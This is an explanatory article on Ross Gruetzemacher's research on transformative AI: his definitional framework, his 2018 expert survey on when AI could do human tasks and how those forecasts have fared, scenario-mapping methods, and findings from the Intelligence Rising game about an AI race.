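# The Transformative Futures Institute and Ross Gruetzemacher's foresight research on transformative AI

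## What is the Transformative Futures Institute, and what does it mean by transformative AI?

The Transformative Futures Institute is a research organisation that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change society. Its executive director is Ross Gruetzemacher, an assistant professor of business analytics at Wichita State University in Kansas. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on threats to humanity's survival, also lists Gruetzemacher as a research affiliate. Gruetzemacher's connection to Cambridge goes back at least to a research visit in the summer of 2019. According to Gruetzemacher's CV, the Wichita State job began in August 2021, a year after a doctorate at Auburn University with a dissertation called "Forecasting Transformative AI".

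Other people appear under the institute's name mainly in its publications. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has fifteen authors, five of whom gave the institute as an affiliation: Gruetzemacher, Christy Manning, Štěpán Los, Toby Pilditch and Kyle Kilian. All five also gave at least one other institution, so in 2023 the institute was at least partly a network of people with posts elsewhere. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising.

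This work combines forecasting with foresight. Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is, or when it will happen. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2019) did this when they surveyed experts for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which defines transformative AI differently from the definition below. Foresight means exploring several plausible futures in order to prepare for them, with or without probabilities. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), a study of creative work with AI, likens foresight to mapping a landscape of alternative futures, and Intelligence Rising is foresight in this sense. A forecast can be checked against what happens, but a scenario's value depends on whether the people who worked through it end up better prepared, which is much harder to measure.

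In a profile for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that made him a fellow in 2023, Gruetzemacher gives his aim as "safe and beneficial transformative and radically transformative AI". He and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, worked out specific meanings for "transformative" and "radically transformative".

### The trouble with "human-level AI"

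Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) released *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* as a preprint. The journal *Futures* published it in January 2022, after they revised it to include research from 2020 and 2021.

Most earlier writing about powerful AI measured it against the human mind. Researchers used terms such as "human-level AI", "high-level machine intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which all mean roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that these terms are poorly defined and, more importantly, that an AI's similarity to a person is a bad guide to its effects on society. A system could reorganise an economy while lacking abilities that any child has. They see a precedent in the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who in 1965 anticipated machines that could replace people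 in any function in an organisation and discussed them in purely economic terms.

They also had a tactical reason. Many researchers thought the most extreme outcomes were centuries away or impossible. A term for large changes short of those outcomes would let these sceptics join the conversation.

"Transformative AI" was already in circulation as that name, but its users disagreed about what it covered. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect four definitions:

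- Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) meant future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Allan Dafoe, who ran an AI governance programme at Oxford (2018), meant advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power".
- Michael Horowitz, a political scientist (2018), meant AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.
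- Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019) meant systems whose long-term effects may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution.

The definitions leave unclear how large a change in wealth must be to count as "radical," and how much lies between playing a video game and superintelligence. The comparisons with the industrial revolution are more specific, but it is still uncertain what would count as comparable. The definitions also conflict. A superintelligent machine that remade the world would be transformative under Karnofsky's definition, which has no upper limit, but not under Horowitz's.

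Meanwhile, consultants, think tanks and the White House were using "transforming" to describe effects that AI was already having on banks and offices. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2030" could therefore mean a new era in history or just organizations buying new software.

### Irreversible, broad, extreme

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone redefine transformative AI using the history of technology. They examine what major technological changes have in common and how they differ, and from this derive one requirement and two dimensions.

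They require the change to be practically irreversible. They start from the economist Aviel Verbruggen's definition, under which a change is irreversible if its effects last, if revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, so they call a change practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

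A technology can pass this test in two ways. People may come to depend on it, as they do on electricity. Removing electricity now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that many people would probably die. Or the technology may permanently change incentives. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations behind any war between great powers, and no treaty can erase the knowledge of how to build them. Economists call the general pattern lock-in, which means that once enough people have adopted something, it becomes very hard to abandon, even if it was a poor choice. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still standard, as a mild example.

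Irreversibility cannot be enough, since nobody would say that the QWERTY keyboard transformed society. Requiring it also excludes some very important problems. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing that humanity has made progress against such biases over the past century and can therefore reverse them to a significant degree. This follows from their definition, but it means that "transformative" does not measure how serious a harm is.

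The first dimension, breadth, is the number of areas of life that a change affects. It draws on the economists' idea of a general purpose technology, which starts with much room for improvement, becomes widely used for many purposes, and has many spillover effects. Steam engines, electricity and computers qualify, but nuclear technology does not because its effects stayed within a few domains, such as warfare and energy.

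Extremity is the size of the change relative to its period. Electricity altered nearly everything people do, but on its own it did not change the long-run trends in human welfare as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE to the late twentieth century. Even on a logarithmic scale, which flattens growth, both lines turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the industrial revolution a phase transition, after which the old parameters of the economy no longer held.

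That plot supports only half of the comparison that Karnofsky made popular. It starts in 2000 BCE, thousands of years after farming began, so it cannot show how the agricultural revolution affected either measure. For that revolution, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rely on the change in how people lived, from hunting and gathering to large settled civilisations. This is a reasonable argument, but it differs from one based on a sharp change in a graph.

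### The three levels and the paths to them

Combining the requirement with the two dimensions produces three levels.

| Level | Test | Historical analogue | Plausible path for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Could cause practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons |
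| Transformative AI (TAI) | Could cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Scaled-up language models; offline reinforcement learning |
| Radically transformative AI (RTAI) | Meets the test for TAI, and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks; automated science |

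AI also qualifies as RTAI if it could reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The paper's example is the inequality that colonialism left between nations, which RTAI might erase or entrench further. This criterion is compatible with the framework's reliance on changes that no one can undo, because what a motivated group can undo in practice depends on its tools, and RTAI would be a new tool.

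Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the narrow level of transformation required no further technical progress. Cheap mass surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, though this would depend more on politics than on engineering. Drone swarms could change conflict much as nuclear weapons had.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offered two paths to TAI, as examples and not as predictions. The less familiar one is offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. That works in a video game, but a hospital cannot let a program experiment on patients. An offline method learns instead from records of past human decisions. The system may come to favour actions that are rare in those records, where its estimates of the outcome are least reliable. This problem is called distributional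 shift. They cited a 2020 technique, conservative Q-learning, as evidence that researchers were beginning to contain it. If researchers solved it, organisations could automate whole chains of decisions in business, healthcare and robotics, whereas most AI of the time only supplied predictions to a human who decided.

The other path was language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. By 2020 researchers had shown that large models could learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, and that performance kept improving with more data and larger models, with no sign of levelling off. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected this to lead to practical "language user interfaces", through which people would operate computers by talking to them. They add in a footnote that AI researchers would probably find this path more plausible than the first.

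They called RTAI more speculative. It might come from combining language interfaces with decision-making systems, which humans and machines would improve together over many rounds until the systems could replace most current jobs. It might also come from automating substantive parts of science, if that accelerated discovery enough to match the industrial revolution. Either could happen through many specialised services, without any single machine that resembles a human mind.

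They thought TAI could plausibly arrive within about a decade. AI can spread through existing computers and networks, whereas electricity required new wiring. They worried that such a fast transition might not give entrepreneurs the time they had with earlier technologies to find new work for people who lost their jobs.

### The levels in late 2026

The bet on language models has proved correct, at least about the technology. Conversation is now an ordinary way to operate a computer, and the same few models serve programmers, students, doctors and office workers, as a general purpose technology would. Irreversibility is harder to judge. Developers have released the trained parameters of many capable models, and no group could now recall every copy, so the knowledge, like that of nuclear weapons, can't be withdrawn. However, people don't depend on language models the way they depend on electricity.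 Losing every model tomorrow would be expensive and disruptive, but hospitals could still run.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named a pervasive rise in economic productivity as a key indicator of TAI-level change, but such a rise has not clearly appeared. The boom in data centre construction is easy to mistake for one because building a data centre adds to output that year, whatever its chips go on to do. Productivity rises only if people produce more for each hour they work.

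The lack of measured productivity gains counts less against calling present systems TAI than it seems to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that general purpose technologies often raise productivity late, after much of the early room for improvement is used up and other inventions have grown around them. Economists were already describing AI as being in such a lag when the two wrote. Their definition also depends on what a technology could do, so a system can qualify years before productivity statistics change. Today's language models therefore qualify as TAI on potential, with their main economic effect still to come. However, a technology that was never going to raise productivity would look the same in its early years, so the lag explains why the evidence is missing but is not itself evidence that the gains will come.

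Automated science, the path to RTAI, has advanced faster. In May 2022 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave Gruetzemacher $45,907 to review AI-based research tools and the history of their adoption (WSU Foundation, 2022, *WSU professor receives Alfred P. Sloan Foundation grant for AI research*). The review was meant to prepare for a study of Elicit, a program intended to make researchers more productive.

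Four years later, AI systems produce the research themselves, at least in mathematics. They find new proofs and algorithms, often with a mathematician choosing the problem and checking the answer.

These results satisfy the first half of the path, the automation of substantive parts of science. The second half is a speed-up on the scale of the industrial revolution. Mathematical results are poor evidence of that, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or planning permission, and a computer can check it. Discoveries affect the trends in health and wealth that define RTAI through things like new drugs and power plants, which take years of work in the physical world. For now, the results better fit the narrow level, as a lasting change to one field. But they make RTAI easier to take seriously than it was in 2022, when the best evidence for it was a trend in reinforcement learning and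 in models that combine text with images.

### Where the framework strains

The framework's most consequential choice is to define levels of AI by their potential effects on society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that no one can know in advance what a given kind of AI will do to society, and that a definition based on observed effects would be useless for preparing. They concede that judgements of potential are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain", and they ask for a more rigorous method, including pooling expert opinion. Until such a method exists, a label like "TAI" is a forecast without a probability or a date, and two analysts who agree on every fact about a system can still put it on different levels.

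Another problem is that the framework ranks past technologies by what they have done but AI by what it could do. Nuclear weapons illustrate the narrow level because they have changed warfare and diplomacy. Judged by what they could do, they belong at a higher level, since a full-scale nuclear war would wreck most aspects of life and severely worsen every measure of well-being. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come close to this objection when they grant that surveillance might lead to robust authoritarianism, or autonomous weapons to an unprecedented war between great powers, with effects much wider than the narrow level suggests, but they leave the matter open.

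The same example challenges the assumption that breadth and extremity rise together. The three levels fit on a single scale only because the framework never treats the two separately, so it has no level for a technology with a single use and enormous consequences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge in a footnote that exceptions may exist and say that they set them aside for pragmatic reasons. This omission matters less for economic forecasting than for the study of catastrophic risk, because an AI system that was good only at designing pathogens would be such an exception.

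Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare TAI to electricity and the narrow level to the nuclear bomb, but they compare RTAI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which grew out of clusters of inventions and the societies around them. They justify this by arguing that AI is less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. This is a good answer, but it makes it less clear what the label applies to, since their definition refers to "any AI technology or application". They also write that one critical technology seems to have set off each revolution, plant cultivation for the agricultural and steam power for the industrial. The two claims are compatible if a single invention can start a revolution that it could not have completed alone.

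Steam power eventually remade society, while nuclear weapons changed one domain and did not directly lead to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore do not claim that AI will reach the levels in order. RTAI could follow a long period of TAI, which would give governments warning as the effects built up. A sudden technical advance could also bring RTAI with no smaller transformation beforehand, leaving less warning. They recommend preparing for both possibilities.

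## How did Gruetzemacher forecast transformative AI, and how have the forecasts held up?

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn, and his colleagues there, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee, asked randomly chosen attendees of three AI conferences when machines would be able to do the work that people are paid for. Two of the conferences, ICML and IJCAI, are large general meetings, held back to back in Stockholm that year. The third, the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level AI (HLAI) in Prague, drew people interested specifically in human-level machines. The team collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The preprint reports completion rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, but its own counts give 41.6% and 37.5%, so the Prague attendees were not more likely to complete the survey.

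Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined "transformative AI" here as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. This definition differs from the one in the later paper with Whittlestone and has no test of irreversibility. The questionnaire avoided the term, along with every name for human-level AI, and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. A system might handle half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Earlier surveys had shown that such forecasts depend heavily on wording. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 45 years away, but it was 120 years away when the question was about machines outperforming people at all jobs, which was meant to be logically equivalent.

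The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents then forecast dates for five scenarios, which were "narrow" if many specialised systems together covered the given share of tasks and "broad" if a single system did.

| Scenario | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance |
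|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The same people, on the same day, gave slightly inconsistent answers to the two kinds of question. If AI goes from 40% of tasks in year five to 60% in year ten, it should pass 50% after about seven and a half years, but the median answer to the direct question was ten.

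### Combining the answers

Each respondent gave three dates per scenario, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set. This curve covers only positive numbers and rises to a peak before falling in a long tail, so it suits a date that could be soon or very far off but can't be in the past. It is defined by two numbers, its shape and scale, which usually aren't enough to match three answers exactly, so the team used least squares to find the curve with the smallest total squared error.

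They combined the curves by taking the median probability across respondents for each future year. If three people's curves give 20%, 50% and 90% for 2043, the group's forecast for 2043 is 50%. Averaging dates would have given a few extreme answers too much weight. For narrow systems doing 90% of tasks, the mean date for a 50% chance was 65 years away, while the median was 25.

Fifteen people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which was treated as "never" in the analysis. All fifteen did so for both 99% scenarios. These answers seem to have been left out of the fitting because there was no way to treat them numerically. Leaving them out would make the group's forecast somewhat too early, since they came from the most sceptical people.

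### The Prague effect

Which conference people attended predicted their forecasts better than their job, region or gender did. In a regression that held those factors constant, HLAI attendees expected a 50% chance of the 90% and 99% scenarios in roughly half as many years as the others did, assuming the paper's logarithms are natural. They also gave narrower ranges.

Self-selection is the most likely reason for the difference. People who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to travel to a conference about building it. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the groups recruited from conferences on general AI also gave the shortest timelines. HLAI attendees might also have known more about the subject, and the survey answers can't show which explanation is right.

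The narrower ranges are weak evidence of greater confidence. Uncertainty was measured as the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates, so someone who halves the time until their 10%, 50% and 90% dates also halves the range, even though it is no narrower in proportion to the median. In the regression, attending HLAI shrank the range by nearly the same factor as the median for three of the five scenarios.

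Gruetzemacher and colleagues also tried to identify poor forecasters. They asked respondents for the probability of four near-term events and flagged anyone who answered 0% or 100% for any of them, since nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. This "naïve calibration" test flagged 41 of the 157 respondents they counted as experts. Adding the flag to the regression left the HLAI effect in place and improved the model's fit for the most extreme scenario, but the results for the other scenarios showed no clear pattern, and the researchers called the test inconclusive. That result was almost inevitable, because checking calibration requires knowing whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time.

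*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) is the journal version of the survey. It replaces "experts" with "practitioners" and shifts the emphasis from "transformative AI" to "extreme labor displacement". The main medians barely changed, with 21.5% becoming 22%. The abstract adds that HLAI attendees gave a 50% chance of 90% displacement within 15 years. It also gives a 10% chance of AI doing 99% of tasks within 15 years, whereas the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broad one. The preprint's 15-year figure is for a broad system doing 90% of tasks, so the journal version's figure may be an error or the result of a new analysis.

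The new title also claims more than the survey questions can support. Respondents estimated when AI could feasibly do a task, but employers may keep paying people to do it for years after that.

### Scoring the forecasts

Two of the near-term questions concerned self-driving cars. No level-five car, which can drive itself anywhere, was available by the end of 2021. Level four, which covers driving without human help in a limited area, is harder to score. By the end of 2019 Waymo was giving a small group of early users in Phoenix rides with nobody at the wheel, so the result depends on what counts as available. The Stockholm group also estimated the probability that OpenAI's bots would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. The bots lost to professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018 and beat the reigning champions in April 2019. The preprint describes this question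 as "very near-term" but doesn't include its deadline. It also omits the probabilities that people gave, so readers can't judge from the outcomes who forecast well.

The forecasts of task shares are even harder to check, because nobody has measured the share of all paid tasks that AI can do. In 2018, respondents' estimates of the share AI could already do covered the whole possible range. They disagreed about what the question meant as much as about the technology.

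The Remote Labor Index, a test that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, offers a partial check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% at the start, and newer models have since scored much higher. A straight line between the survey's forecasts for 2023 and 2028 gives about 49% for October 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, which excludes work done by hand or in person, such as nursing, cooking and building. Leaving that work out makes the scores too high as a guide to all paid work, but grading whole projects lowers them, since an agent can fail a project because of one bad part even if it did the rest well.

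The forecast of 40% for 2023 was probably too high, since AI could finish few whole projects even in 2025. The forecast of 60% for 2028 can't be scored yet, but it covers all paid work, so reaching it would require very fast progress in robotics.

Other experts have since moved their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The closest scenario in Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey, one system doing 99% of tasks, had a median of 2068. If the newer estimates are right, his respondents' date for that scenario was too late, though a change in expert opinion is weaker evidence of this than actual events would be.

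Another reason for caution is that, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. The survey's forecast of 25 years for 90% of tasks and the HLAI attendees' forecast of 15 years fall at the two ends of that range.

A median can also hide how far experts disagree. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%.

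The newest surveys also separate AI's capabilities from its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) treats the progress of capabilities and their spread through the economy as separate questions, and notes that standard economic models give ambiguous predictions about the spread. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and proven forecasters took part, and their predictions included how many American adults will be in the labour force. Official statistics will eventually show how accurate those labour force predictions were, which they could never do for forecasts of the share of tasks that AI could feasibly perform.

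### The compute forecast

The clearest miss in the 2018 survey was about computing power. Respondents saw an OpenAI chart showing that the computation used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Their combined forecast gave a probability of over 75% that the trend would continue for another ten years.

Computing that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 10.8 times a year, or about 20 billion-fold in ten years. If the largest training run of 2018 cost $1 million and computing then became a hundred times cheaper, the largest run of 2028 would still cost around $200 trillion on this trend, more than the yearly output of the world economy.

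Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At a factor of five, it would have grown about 390,000-fold over the eight years to mid-2026. The trend on the chart required 180-million-fold growth, about 460 times as much. The ten-year period ends in 2028, and catching up by then would take more than 50,000-fold growth in two years.

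The paper also describes the question as being about "continuing exponential increases", and respondents who read it that way, rather than as a doubling every 3.5 months, have been right so far. The error comes from a small difference in speed, since growth of four to six times a year is a doubling every five or six months. The early trend also started from cheap experiments, so budgets could at first grow much faster than was sustainable. RAND's review rates compute trends among the more reliable signals in AI forecasting, and this case suggests also checking who would pay for continued growth.

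The forecasting error undermined the other forecasts less than it might have, because better algorithms also let developers get more from the same computation. The respondents thought compute was very important, and about half said that giving all researchers unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress.

### Maps of the routes to advanced AI

A median date doesn't describe how AI would become transformative or which developments would show that this was coming. Gruetzemacher came to regard dates alone as poor forecasts, and looked to scenario planning for better ones.

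*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) starts from a 2009 meeting where thirteen researchers tried and failed to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. Each tended to favour the route that matched their own research, and they produced only a loose set of milestones, from learning video games to holding down ordinary jobs. One organiser later compared the problem to a mountain with many paths, where nobody can tell which is easiest until they reach the top.

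Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose drawing all the paths, using a group of methods they call "scenario mapping". Each scenario is a point in a network, and arrows show which scenarios help cause others. Traditional scenario planning usually compares two to eight futures. Scenario network mapping, the technique they favour for this purpose, typically includes 30 to 50, which about twenty people develop over several days of workshops.

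Another version, the fuzzy cognitive map, adds numbers. A map might include cheap chips, large language models and public opposition to AI. Each factor has a value, and each arrow has a weight for how strongly one factor raises or lowers another. A computer repeatedly recalculates every value from the ones that feed into it until the values stop changing. A planner can then raise one value and see how the rest change. Experts supply the weights, so the calculation adds consistency but no new evidence about AI.

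Gruetzemacher and Paradice saw little downside to trying these maps, though they acknowledged that planners normally use them for markets and the spread of technologies, and seldom for the technical parts of an unfinished technology. A network would have suited the 2009 group better than a single route because it could include every member's preferred route, but the group could not have used it to tell which routes would work.

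Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI*, made these maps part of a larger framework. Its new technique, judgmental distillation mapping, combines many separate forecasts into one map of technologies with probabilities over time. Such a map could be more useful than a date, because a government that saw one technology arrive early could look up what it was expected to lead to. But making the map would take a lot of expert time, since a network of 40 scenarios has 1,560 possible arrows and even a small fraction of those would require many judgements. Gruetzemacher's 2020 dissertation demonstrated a range of forecasting techniques on transformative AI, but the research agenda he co-wrote that year still listed the full framework as untried in practice.

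### What forecasters wanted to know in 2020

The agenda used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting. In its usual form, experts answer questions separately, see the group's anonymous answers, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or loudest. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also suggested combining Delphi with scenario mapping.

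In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues set out to list the questions and methods that researchers should prioritise. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, forecasting or foresight, and 15 took part. Participants first suggested priorities in open-ended answers. The team merged these into lists and sent the lists back for comment. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. There was only one round of scoring, so nobody revised a score after seeing the others'.

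Participants rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with an average score of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers, at 4.54. They also thought it important to learn how well long-term forecasting works (4.1), but testing a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years, and they gave this question the lowest feasibility score of any, 2.13.

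Among methods, hybrids of statistics and human judgement scored highest for importance, at 4.52, followed by finding clear things to forecast, at 4.29. The Delphi itself scored 3.69, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Simple trend extrapolation scored well for both importance and feasibility, while role-playing games scored low for importance but high for feasibility.

The exact order means little because only six people scored hybrid methods, and if one of them had changed a 5 to a 3, the average would have fallen below that for clear targets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suspected that practitioners were overrepresented among the respondents. Still, the list has held up well as a record of what a small field worried about.

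### Which methods caught on

Extrapolation has become central to AI forecasting. RAND's review relies heavily on two organisations that track trends, Epoch AI and METR. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human professional. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Hybrid methods have also become popular. Epoch AI's GATE model, for example, combines forecasts of AI capability with a model of the economy.

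Prediction markets and public forecasting platforms have become more popular than their 2020 scores would suggest. The review devotes a section to them and cites Metaculus, where the median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Their popularity doesn't prove the participants wrong, because a popular method can be inaccurate. Delphi studies have also continued, and the review cites a count of 13 such studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024.

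Scenario mapping has had less success. The review's chapter on methods covers surveys, markets, models based on computing power and trends, but not networks of scenarios. The scenarios it discusses most are single detailed stories, such as *AI 2027*, which follows one path from current systems to AI that automates its own research. Such a story is much easier to read than a network, and critics can point to the exact step that seems implausible.

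Related methods are used on a smaller scale. One is morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertainties, gives several options for each, and examines how the options combine. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for survey participants, applies it to AI risk. It says that comprehensive scenario modelling is lacking and names Gruetzemacher among the few exceptions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis with Delphi-inspired expert groups to write AI scenarios. RAND's review recommends exploratory scenario modelling to supplement current work on AI's economic effects, and cites *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). Kyle Kilian later listed the Transformative Futures Institute as an affiliation, so the approach has survived partly through people close to Gruetzemacher.

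The review's broader advice matches Gruetzemacher's 2019 position. It recommends that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios, and warns against planning around a single date. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.

The agenda's top priority remains largely unmet. Sarma and colleagues write that the field still lacks resolved forecasts of general AI to learn from, and that nobody has systematically tested its most influential models. They recommend tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with records of who does well. In an early experiment of this kind by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, AI experts and skilled general forecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the general forecasters' predictions were still too low.

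## What did 43 games about an AI race show?

The forecasters behind the 2020 research agenda rated role-playing games as easy to run but not very important. By then Gruetzemacher had helped design one, Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI.

The game originated outside the Transformative Futures Institute. Shahar Avin of CSER conceived it after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in July 2017, where he role-played the future of AI with two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game, that session "did not end well". Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox of Oxford spent the next two years developing the idea as a free-form exercise in which players could attempt anything and a facilitator decided what happened. One session, with three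 players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a general AI that might or might not be safe, and China about to found a small city on Mars.

After more than 30 such events, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) that the scenarios varied too much to show clear patterns. They and several collaborators had begun turning the exercise into a structured game in September 2019, and an online version followed during the pandemic. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, has owned the game since 2024.

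Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated game in which teams play organisations or states and decide what to do as a scenario develops. It takes an afternoon, whereas a full-scale military wargame can take a week to play and a year to prepare.

### How a turn works

A game usually has four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI "talent", which in later versions stands for data and computing power as well as researchers.

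The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions for the turn. These can be anything the players think of, such as recruiting scientists, hacking a rival or blockading Taiwan. Each team also divides its talent between research and products. The rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, require at least one of the two actions to be public. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done.

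Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which each advance unlocks later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning. On the slides, a team that develops a general language model gains a unit of talent. It can then build a text-continuation product, which adds to its budget, or an automated propaganda system, which adds to its soft power. The fourth and last level leads to RTAI, AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

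The facilitator then decides what follows from each action, which is called adjudication. Dice determine part of the result. In the slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success, and the 2020 version gave a research project one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one die succeeds a third of the time and a project with three dice about 70% of the time. The facilitator also has to judge how difficult each action is, because no rulebook can cover every action players might invent.

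A team wins if one of its powers stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn, or if it develops RTAI safely. Everyone loses if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, reaches zero, or if anyone develops RTAI without adequate safety measures.

### The safety roll

A team that deploys RTAI rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach RTAI on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone.

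Suppose, using invented numbers, that three teams deploy RTAI and each has a 0.7 chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all three pass is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A single joint project with a 0.7 chance would be about twice as likely to end well, and each of the three teams would need a chance of about 0.89 to match it. The rule therefore makes it dangerous for several teams to deploy RTAI, even if each is fairly careful.

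### Three facilitators' memories

The 2025 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Avin facilitated 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five had 20 to 60. Those five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including four at AI companies, seven at think tanks or non-profits, and thirteen on university or other training courses.

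These players knew much more about AI than the public does. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. A further 14 games had at least a couple of such people, so at least 39 of the 43 games included people from the field.

Written records cover only some of the 43 games. Facilitators filled in a record form for 17 and wrote client reports for about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision makers need to know, what kept recurring in the games, and how their own views had changed. The three facilitators then worked together to group their answers.

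The facilitators made separate lists, which kept them from influencing one another at that stage, but they acknowledge that they had been sharing lessons for years. The results are what three experienced people remember, with frequencies given as "often" or "usually" rather than as counts.

### What happened in the games

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered, but put most of their talent into more capable AI. They then ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. The facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the option of waiting in almost every game, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

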